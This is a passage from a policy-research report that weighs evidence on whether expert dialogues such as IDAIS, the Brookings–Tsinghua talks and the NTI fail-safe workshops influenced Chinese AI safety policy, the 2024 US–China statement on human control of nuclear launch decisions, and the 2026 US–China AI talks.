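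Yao's standing comes from his science. Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024, and his undergraduate program at Tsinghua has trained the founders of some of China's leading AI companies. Yao does not soften his message for Chinese audiences. At that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said of machines more powerful than humans that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi's letter shows that Yao has kept the leadership's favor despite such views, though Xi was praising his scientific work.

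Fu spent her career in the foreign ministry and now heads the Tsinghua center that runs the security dialogue with Brookings. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable. When CnAISDA launched, she presented it in Paris and in an English-language newspaper article. In the article she also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, so she evidently doesn't just relay the views of her fellow signatories.

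Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance and runs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. In November 2025 he and a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organizes. They proposed international protocols for halting a model's deployment once someone identifies a catastrophic risk. But Concordia AI points out in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mention AI and do not discuss its safety. Zeng's ideas apparently did not make it into the speeches.

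None of this shows what the four experts told any leader, or whether they mentioned IDAIS. Xiao Qian, Fu's deputy at the Tsinghua center, is not especially optimistic about experts' influence. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: companies and universities understand frontier AI, but governments make the decisions. She names IDAIS as one of the places where experts already discuss the technical issues, and says the main obstacles are political.

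### Official texts since 2021

China's leaders have mentioned the dangers of advanced AI more often and more specifically since the dialogues began. The table shows how strongly the evidence connects each main text with IDAIS.

| Date | Text | Wording | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | None; older than IDAIS |
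| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | An "AI safety supervision and regulation system" | No trace of any specific request |
| April 2025 | Xi's remarks to the Politburo | "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" | Textual match, weak |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | "circuit breakers and one-click control" | Textual match, moderate |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | Textual match, weak |

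Xi also said in 2026 that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". In English translation, this matches word for word a phrase in the science ministry's 2021 norms, which predate the dialogues. A researcher who didn't know about the norms might easily have credited the wording to the scientists.

Between 2021 and 2023, China issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, mostly to control what people could see and say online. In October 2023, before the organizers published the Oxford statement, Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Chinese officials have cited as the basis for much of their later work.

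**The Third Plenum decision.** At its Third Plenum in July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. The Committee holds this meeting every few years to set economic and social policy. The scientists had presented their red lines to officials in Beijing four months earlier. Singer and colleagues consider the decision the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then.

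But the decision doesn't specify which dangers the system should address. The Chinese word for safety also means security, and Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) translates the same phrase as "AI security supervision system". The clause appears among public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, and the official explanation mentions jobs, privacy and international norms. One provincial official, interpreting the decision in a later article in the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology", but the decision itself contains no red line, capability threshold or duty to register models.

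**Xi's remarks to the Politburo.** On April 25, 2025, the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first since 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the official summary, reports that Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Most of what he said was about chips, software, data and industry.

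ChinaTalk's analyst noticed that this resembles the early warning thresholds in CnAISDA's Paris document, and concluded that the thinking of Yao and Xue was "finding resonance at the very top". Singer and colleagues say more cautiously that the CnAISDA group "may be" influencing the leadership. The guess is reasonable, since the Venice signatories had also asked for early warnings and emergency plans seven months earlier.

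A more ordinary explanation for the wording is that Xi may have been treating AI as one more hazard and using the vocabulary that Chinese officials use for hazards in general. The official English text of the CPC Central Committee's Third Plenum decision, *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024), calls for better "disease monitoring and early warning" and "emergency response" in its clause on public health. Xi's 2025 list for AI is nearly the same.

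The preparation for these sessions also makes a last-minute influence unlikely. Party staff choose a lecturer and may rehearse the lecture with him several times, and one professor said he prepared for more than three months. Planning for the April session could have started before CnAISDA presented its document in February. The April lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is not one of the four experts in the Carnegie study. He has called AI a double-edged sword. Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence. Party leaders could evidently hear about such risks from scientists outside the CnAISDA group.

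Xi also described AI as an "international public good", a phrase that ChinaTalk's analyst thinks may have come from Xue's report and the Venice statement. But the analyst points out that Xi was talking about spreading AI's benefits, especially to poorer countries. The scientists had used the phrase to mean protecting everyone from AI's dangers.

**The AI Safety Governance Framework** is advice on AI risks from TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. It released the first version on September 9, 2024, the day after the Venice meeting ended, so only the Oxford and Beijing statements could have influenced it. Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) notes that this version already discusses the risks of losing control of advanced AI and of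 AI making chemical and biological weapons easier to build. The introduction to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gives the framework's purpose as implementing Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

The second version, from September 2025, contains more of what the scientists wanted than any other Chinese government text discussed here. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), it advises developers to keep humans in charge at critical stages and to build in ways of stopping a system in an emergency. The Oxford signatories had asked for the ability to shut down dangerous systems immediately. The drafters also recommend removing sensitive material about weapons of mass destruction from training data, which the scientists did not ask for until the London meeting seven months later.

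Matching words can still have different meanings. At one point the drafters warn of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might get hold of it. The same phrase in an IDAIS statement would usually refer to an AI system that humans can no longer stop.

The framework also has five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary for European standards bodies, explains that the level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. The scientists' thresholds, by contrast, depend only on dangerous capabilities. The framework is not binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such advice into binding standards faster than the United States would. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organizations to help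 draft a formal standard for grading risks.

Many people could have contributed these ideas to the framework. Its drafters acknowledge leading research labs, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, and they were responding to a year in which powerful open-source models had spread widely. Hong Yanqing, a law professor who wrote an explanation of the framework in Chinese, considers its attention to existential risks one of the most important changes. China Daily (2025) reported another commentary, on the regulator's website, in which a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the framework aims to protect humanity's long-term survival. The lab had co-hosted an IDAIS meeting two months earlier, which makes influence from the dialogues plausible, but neither commentator is reported to have credited them.

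**Xi's speech in Shanghai.** On July 17, 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in person for the first time. According to the official transcript, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he made safety one of his four main points, repeated his 2025 list of monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost exactly, and ended with the call to prevent a loss of control.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, believes this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. He had raised it in January, but about future technologies in general. She isn't sure he meant what AI safety researchers mean by the term. The day before, an essay in the Party's main theory journal had used "human control" more broadly, to include people keeping their own judgment and power as they rely more on machines.

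Another contributor to the forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, has a simpler explanation for the change. When Chinese models were far behind, the government could treat dangerous capabilities as a distant problem that mostly concerned Americans. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, China faces the dangers too, and a government that wants to lead on AI abroad has to show that it takes them seriously. This explains the timing better than the dialogues do, since the scientists had been making the same argument for almost three years.

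Xi also encouraged open-source AI without mentioning its risks, siding with the industry on the most concrete disagreement between the scientists and Chinese industrial policy. Three months earlier, the London signatories had said that delay matters most for open-weight models.

China's security services have their own reasons for wanting more control over AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Like the London signatories, he was worried about AI that finds flaws in computer systems, but he was also worried about espionage, political rumors and threats to "ideological security". If China sets up strict controls on AI, the security ministry will be at least as likely a cause as the scientists.

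### Testing the claims of influence

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang called the IDAIS statements a "critical and credible" source of references for the "policies and regulations" of many governments, including China's. He was describing past influence in September 2024, so only Chinese policies from the previous eleven months can support his claim, which leaves very few candidates.

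The Third Plenum decision is too vague to test. The first version of the governance framework is a better candidate because it covers loss of control and dangerous weapons, and it was about to come out when Zhang spoke, so he could have known what was in it. But its introduction credits Xi's initiative, and no public record shows that the drafters used an IDAIS statement. The claim about regulations looks even weaker than the one about policies, because Sheehan and Singer say that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

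Zhang may still be right, since "references" could mean only that officials read the statement while preparing a policy. They read many things at that stage, and a statement signed by Yao, Xue and Fu would be an obvious one to include. The influence remains a claim until an official or a drafting record confirms it.

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the dialogue's hosts, reports that Chinese officials welcomed the red lines in March 2024, but it mentions no decision. This would be stronger evidence of influence if supportive policy had soon followed. Instead, one Chinese standard dropped its reference to long-term risks. Elmgren and Guest found that an early draft of TC260's technical standard for generative AI had mentioned "long-term risks", including deception and biological weapons. TC260 then began turning this into a more authoritative national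 standard, and omitted these risks from the first draft in May 2024, ten weeks after the March meeting.

The omission doesn't prove that the officials who met the scientists were insincere, since they may have had nothing to do with that standard. It does show that any enthusiasm they had did not reach the people writing the rules. China's regulators seem to have kept the same priorities since then. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that they still focused mainly on information security and content, and that Chinese developers treated safety as a matter of compliance.

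### What CnAISDA has done

CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, with Tsinghua at its center. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, names eight founders. Three of them have also hosted IDAIS meetings, namely the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The others include CAICT, the government research academy.

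In its first year, the CnAISDA network had no dedicated staff, no budget and no website in Chinese, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 follow-up by the three researchers behind the Carnegie study. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and over 100 full-time employees. An official from China's powerful planning agency has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but the network's exact place in the state remains unclear.

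CnAISDA has mainly held meetings. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it ran public panels with foreign experts on subjects such as verification and the risks of AI agents, and Chinese companies renewed their safety commitments under its name. A year later, it organized a closed workshop at the same conference for more than 70 people, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Yao opened the workshop by describing his Tsinghua team's progress on automated tests for frontier models, and Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities. These meetings are useful because they give foreign institutes someone to talk to, which seems to be what the government wanted from CnAISDA.

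CnAISDA does not appear to test models itself, although several of its members do. In November 2025 one of them, CAICT, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, rating two as high risk and nine as medium risk. AI Safety in China reports that in one set of tests, people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The tests address a danger that the scientists had identified, but CAICT has tested AI systems since 2018, long before the dialogues or CnAISDA.

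CAICT published a general report on AI safety at the same time and ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority, because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely in the near term. Four months earlier, CAICT's Wei Kai had taken part in the Shanghai dialogue, where the signatories treated loss of control as a present danger. Whether or not the dialogue changed Wei's view of the urgency, it did not change CAICT's published position.

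The government has also given new testing work to other bodies. The national computer emergency response team announced a program to test AI for cybersecurity in May 2026, under the guidance of several agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026). Beijing had opened a separate center for testing data and AI security in March 2026.

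Even CnAISDA's diplomatic role is not secure. When China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the new organization would replace CnAISDA as the country's main body for AI safety governance. The organization was founded in July 2026, and so far the two coexist. CnAISDA held its workshop the day after Xi celebrated the founding, and it still described itself as China's representative to foreign safety institutes.

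CnAISDA has none of the emergency powers that the Venice signatories wanted each state to give a domestic authority. As of July 2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counted it among at least nine Chinese bodies with an interest in frontier AI and found that none was clearly in charge of evaluating the risks. The request for a domestic authority has therefore had no visible effect in China, unless one counts the Third Plenum's promise of a supervision system, which the government has not yet built.

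## Participants' testimony on the 2024 US-China nuclear statement

On November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Participants in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese security experts connect the statement with their work, and one of their funders has said that it came from that work. This claim is much easier to test than Ya-Qin Zhang's claim that IDAIS had influence, because he named no law or policy.

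### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue grew out of a conference that Tsinghua University hosted in July 2019. People from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked Fu Ying whether her center at Tsinghua would discuss AI and national security with them, and the two teams held their first round in Beijing that October. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the talks at Brookings, worried about an arms race. The two governments barely communicated about military AI, and he thought each might misread what the other was building and end up in a conflict neither wanted.

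The teams had met 11 times by January 2025. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 14 by June 2026. Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, led the American team in 2025. Its members have included Meserole, David Edelman, Ryan Hass of Brookings and Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution. Meserole has since moved to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body. On the Chinese side, Fu and her deputy, Xiao Qian, draw on more than 20 experts.

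The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the security dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Berggruen also co-hosted the IDAIS scientists' meeting in Venice, and Fu has signed IDAIS statements, so the two dialogues share a funder and a senior Chinese participant.

At first the teams published nothing. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it understood the technology, and Meserole thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If one military believes the other doesn't know the dangers, it may conclude that being careful will only leave it behind. After reading the memos, neither team could say that the other was unaware of the dangers.

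Schneider wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon did something nobody had intended, and she made sure the weapon could have belonged to either country. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. One of her first scenarios involved AI and the use of nuclear weapons. She had been unsure whether the group was ready for it, but it was.

The teams also found that they used the same words for different things. The American definition of an autonomous weapon includes any weapon that can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it, even if an operator can override it. China has tended to count only weapons with no human oversight that nobody can switch off, as Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) explains. China could therefore support a ban on autonomous weapons that would cover hardly any real ones.

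The American and Chinese teams responded with Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, first published on August 30, 2024. Each side wrote its own glossary so that readers could compare them, though people often describe the result as a shared glossary. The American definitions come from government publications where possible, but none of them is official. In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 more terms, all about risk, and each side then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

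In one of these newer entries, the Americans define "loss of control" as a situation where humans can't direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it is capable of deception, self-improvement or self-replication. The scientists had set red lines against all three in Beijing a year earlier. The overlap suggests that the security experts had started to worry about some of the same things as the scientists, but it isn't evidence of borrowing, because these were standard terms in AI safety by 2025.

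### What the participants claimed

Eight weeks after the Lima meeting, members of both teams spoke at a public event. The automated transcript, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), is garbled in places, but the main claims are clear.

Kahl said that the experts had agreed that humans should remain in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that "we're proud to say" the presidents had "endorsed this principle". Taken literally, this means only that the experts agreed before the presidents did, but "proud" and "endorsed" suggest that he believed the presidents had adopted the principle from the dialogue.

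Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, went much further. He said the progress on human control "came from the publication of a common glossary", and praised the teams "for making this happen". This is the most specific claim anyone has made for the dialogue, but the evidence doesn't support it. The teams published the glossary only 11 weeks before the Lima meeting, and it has no entry on nuclear launch decisions. The closest entry, "meaningful human control", covers weapons in general, and the Americans took it from an existing primer. The word "nuclear" occurs once in the American definitions, in the entry on ammunition.

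Forrest may have meant that years of arguing over definitions had helped the two sides understand each other better. That claim is more plausible, but it can't be checked against the text, and he had paid for the work.

Meserole was more careful. He had theorized that norms on AI could start between the two leading powers and then spread, as he thinks happened with nuclear weapons. He said there was now "some evidence" that the theory was credible. He didn't explain how the experts' agreement had reached either president.

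Xiao didn't claim credit for the nuclear statement. She said the dialogue had achieved its original aims of establishing a channel of communication and some trust among the experts, but that tension between the countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". She thought scholars should do the research before their governments are ready to talk.

Other Chinese accounts leave out the connection too. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), a report on the event in the state newspaper China Daily, presents the glossary as a key outcome but does not mention Kahl's remark about the presidents. In the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Fu's center, calls the Lima consensus a "clear red line" without suggesting that his center's dialogue helped bring it about.

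This difference between the two sides may partly reflect their incentives. A Chinese scholar presumably gains little by saying publicly that Xi took an idea from a meeting with Americans, while American think tanks have to show their donors results. Even Edelman, one of the dialogue's strongest defenders, told Brookings in 2026 that unofficial talks could never claim more access than official ones, and that he hoped they contributed better ideas.

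### How the idea reached Lima

The idea was American policy before it appeared in any public account of the dialogue. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, urged a national commission on AI to recommend human control over all nuclear decisions. It says the commission did so in its final report, and that the report influenced the 2022 review. The association is also an interested party claiming credit, but its account means that at least two groups believe they helped put the same principle into an official text.

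The dialogue's early record doesn't include the principle. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then the president of Brookings, listed what the teams had agreed on after three rounds: AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, and the talks should continue. The point about human oversight could cover nuclear weapons, but the list doesn't mention them.

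The experts may have reached a private understanding on nuclear weapons soon afterward, but it seems more likely that they got the principle from the US government than that the government got it from them. Kahl was a senior Pentagon official in the administration that published the 2022 review, and by January 2025 he had led the American team for "the past couple of years".

Washington then tried to get other countries to adopt the principle. In February 2023 the State Department put it in a draft declaration on the military use of AI, based on a commitment the United States had already made with Britain and France. The department had deleted the passage by November. Bonnie Jenkins, its top arms control official, told reporters that many countries welcomed the passage, but that the subject needed "much more discussion" and she didn't want it to become a stumbling block.

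The White House was meanwhile preparing to raise the principle with the other nuclear powers. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan for the Arms Control Association* (Sullivan, 2023) set out the administration's plans for reducing nuclear risk. In the June speech, Sullivan told the association, which had lobbied the AI commission, that the five recognized nuclear powers could agree on "maintaining a human in the loop for command control and deployment of nuclear weapons", Breaking Defense reported. According to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*, the White House wanted a global accord barring AI from ever authorizing a nuclear strike without a human.

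Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, Bonnie Glaser, a China expert at the German Marshall Fund, told Breaking Defense that the White House was interested in engaging China on AI in nuclear command and control. A Hong Kong newspaper had reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban. At the meeting, they agreed only to hold official talks on AI.

Participants in another unofficial dialogue claim some credit for that agreement. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, one of them said that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the summit's results without Track II talks, because officials need to feel comfortable with a complicated subject before they recommend it to a leader. Former officials in the dialogue can "debrief over a beer" with their old colleagues, and the American team met Pentagon officials before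 its May 2024 round and planned to meet them again afterward. This is a plausible account of how ideas reach officials, but the participant was anonymous, and the article doesn't identify the dialogue as the one run by Brookings and Tsinghua.

Brookings published *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* only after the Woodside summit, but before the official talks began. The paper suggested that the governments start with a few "early wins", such as agreeing that a nuclear launch must always be a human decision. In April 2024 Kahl and Hass wrote in Brookings that the experts in the dialogue had already reached this understanding. By then the White House had been pursuing the idea in public for ten months.

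The official talks in Geneva that May failed, and China showed little sign of changing its position over the summer. At the press briefing after the Lima meeting, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text on AI and nuclear launches at a conference in Seoul (not the AI safety summit held there in May), and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied that he couldn't speak for Beijing, and said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He did not explain what had changed, and his answers on AI did not mention any unofficial talks.

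The wording changed along the way.

| Date | Text | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons |
| February 2023 | Draft US declaration on military AI | Almost the same, for every state that signs |
| June 2023 | Sullivan's proposal for the nuclear powers | "command control and deployment of nuclear weapons" |
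| Early 2024 | Brookings roadmap | "nuclear launch decisions" |
| April 2024 | Kahl and Hass on what the dialogue had agreed | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The presidents' wording is closer to the dialogue's than to US policy, which also covers the information a president relies on. This is the best textual evidence for the dialogue's influence. An expert group that had already found wording acceptable to both sides would have been useful to a negotiator. But negotiators often drop the harder half of a proposal when the other side is reluctant, and the accord that Deccan Herald described in June 2023 was already about authorizing the use of nuclear weapons.

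### What changed for each government

The statement required nothing new of the United States, which already had a stricter policy. China's practice probably didn't change either. The American defense think tank CNAS (2022) reported that both countries' nuclear command and control systems still required human decisions. On the day of the statement, Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI.

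MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, conclude that the two governments negotiated only "the timing and context of the announcement". Each government already thought the restraint was a good idea, and neither made its conduct depend on the other's. The two writers think official talks on AI should work this way, with each side explaining what it does for its own reasons, because trading concessions would require trust that doesn't exist.

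If they are right, nobody can credit the dialogue with making nuclear weapons safer, because both countries would have kept humans in control of them anyway. At most, the dialogue helped the two countries say that they would.

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the statement may look easy to have reached, but writes that it took "more than a year of negotiation". Chinese officials were skeptical of any American proposal to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing, China would be separating itself from an important partner. In a Los Angeles Times story, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Sullivan says that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap".

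He has a reason to make his achievement look difficult, but other evidence supports him. The State Department had removed the same principle from its declaration because some countries might not sign. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes reports that China resisted any nuclear arms talks for months before Lima. An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* thought that Washington wanted China and Russia to say publicly that they wouldn't automate their arsenals, and wasn't accusing them of planning to. China's public assurance was therefore new, and it was what the United States had wanted.

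MacCarthy and Schonander seem right about the weapons, and Sullivan seems right about the diplomacy. That means the dialogue could have influenced only Beijing's decision to make the statement. Washington had adopted the policy and started promoting it before the experts published anything on the subject. If Sullivan's "more than a year" is accurate, the negotiations had also begun by the Woodside summit, before either Brookings article was published.

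The dialogue could still have helped in Beijing, though this is a guess. Fu is a former vice foreign minister, and her team had spent years hearing from retired American officials what the United States wanted and why. If Chinese officials suspected that the proposal was a trap, she or Xiao would have been well placed to reassure them. Sullivan offers a simpler explanation. He says Xi and his foreign minister were convinced in principle that the two countries needed to cooperate on AI, and authorized talks themselves, but didn't consider it urgent. Lima was also Xi's last meeting with Biden as president, and a statement that required little of China was a convenient way to end on good terms.

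The grade is **claimed influence**, with a fairly good textual match. Kahl and Forrest connect the dialogue with the statement, but no official on either side has named the dialogue as a source. Sullivan had an obvious opportunity to do so in his 2026 article. He calls Track II talks "valuable" there but does not say they contributed to the statement, and he adds that there is "no substitute" for direct talks between governments.

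The grade would rise to documented influence with either a Chinese foreign ministry briefing from before the Lima meeting that cited the dialogue or a public statement by one of the officials who negotiated the text. Minutes of the round in which the experts first agreed on the nuclear point, held between December 2020 and April 2024, would also help but couldn't settle the matter. If that round came after Sullivan's speech in June 2023, the experts were probably discussing an idea they had heard from the White House.

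### What human control leaves out

The presidents' statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the steps leading up to it. Satellites and radars detect incoming missiles, software helps assess whether a signal is an attack, and officers pass the result up to the leader. AI could do much of this work without either country breaking the promise made in Lima. If an AI system mistook a harmless rocket for an attack, the president would still control the decision, but would have the wrong information and only a few minutes to decide.

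A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that it is "too early to take a victory lap" because preventing AI from launching weapons by itself does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. The Los Angeles Times reported that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is a much bigger promise than the one they made.

In his essay for Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems "unrealistic" and says that both countries should also consider the possible benefits of using it. He would rather have experts identify the risks at each step of deployment and decision-making and work out red lines that both countries could accept. This is a better use of Track II talks than repeating the general principle, but it is harder because each side has to reveal something about how its systems work.

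He also suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle. Britain and France had already made a broader commitment with the United States before the Lima meeting, so only Russia would still need persuading.

The principle does not cover conventional weapons either. CNAS noted that nuclear systems required human decisions but some shipboard defense systems did not. A crisis between the two navies could therefore start with an automated mistake and reach the presidents only later. The Brookings–Tsinghua games were about this kind of accident, which the presidents made no promise about in Lima.

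### The fail-safe workshops

In another set of unofficial talks with a narrower aim, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, is trying to get every nuclear-armed state to review its "fail-safe" measures, the safeguards against unauthorized, accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. Such a review would examine AI as one of several possible weaknesses, along with cyberattacks and dependence on satellites. The United States has carried out two reviews, in 1990–1992 and 2022–2024.

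NTI and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group that works on nuclear risks, supported workshops with Chinese experts in October 2024 and October 2025. The Grandview Institution hosted the 2025 workshop in Beijing, where the Chinese group included both serving and former officials. According to NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025), the participants agreed that a country could conduct a fail-safe review without negotiation, a treaty or verification, and would not have to share the results.

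This avoids most of the obstacles that Sullivan describes, because China would not be accepting a limit proposed by its rival and would not have to allow inspections. But it would still require some work from China, which in Lima only had to agree to a sentence. Carrying out the recommendations of the first American review took several years and two administrations.

The organizers left Beijing with a list of next steps, most of which outsiders can check. They wanted a joint or coordinated statement by China and the United States, or one by all five recognized nuclear powers, if possible before a major treaty conference in 2026. They planned a third workshop for around October 2026 and were considering another with British, French and Russian participants. They had also secured an invitation for American experts to a 2026 arms control forum in Changsha hosted by the Chinese defense ministry.

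The invitation is a small result, but it is more concrete than anything the Brookings–Tsinghua participants have claimed for their glossary. It would bring the Americans into a meeting run by the ministry responsible for China's military, whereas most Track II participants depend on others to pass their ideas on. NTI is the only source for the invitation, so it counts as claimed influence until the ministry confirms it or publishes a list of participants.

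The main request was for China to conduct a fail-safe review. There was no sign of one by October 2025, when the organizers were still planning how to promote it. It may be hard to tell if they succeed, because most of the recommendations from the first American review remain classified more than thirty years later, and China is usually more secretive about its nuclear forces than the United States.

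## The 2026 US-China AI talks and the proposals that preceded them

The Lima statement was a single sentence, and one of the presidents who made it was about to leave office. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments began new talks on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Scientists and security experts had asked for similar measures, some of them two years earlier. Neither government has said much about why it acted, so most of the evidence about the proposals' influence comes from dates and wording.

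### The official talks

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Afterward the American side said it had raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its technology. The two sides seem to have wanted to discuss different things, the Americans risks and the Chinese export controls. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

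The two governments agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety when President Trump visited Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). AI was a small part of the summit. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* lists it among the subjects the leaders discussed "lightly", and the title of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) is about deals for American workers, farmers and industry. A research center at Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, and thought the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue.

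The first session took place that September, during trade talks in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported it on September 21. Three days later, China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and White House security staff had run the Geneva session, so the AI talks had moved to different officials.

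Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments announced a standing AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but in separate statements. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended "without a formal AI agreement". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) gives China's list, which includes the AI items alongside tariffs, drug enforcement and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. Apart from those eight outcomes, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

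The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement.

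| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next session (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Safeguards in general (November) | Trump: "at least minimum guardrails" | Xi: AI should always remain under human control |
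| Military AI (November) | Bessent: no major operation without a human involved | Not mentioned |

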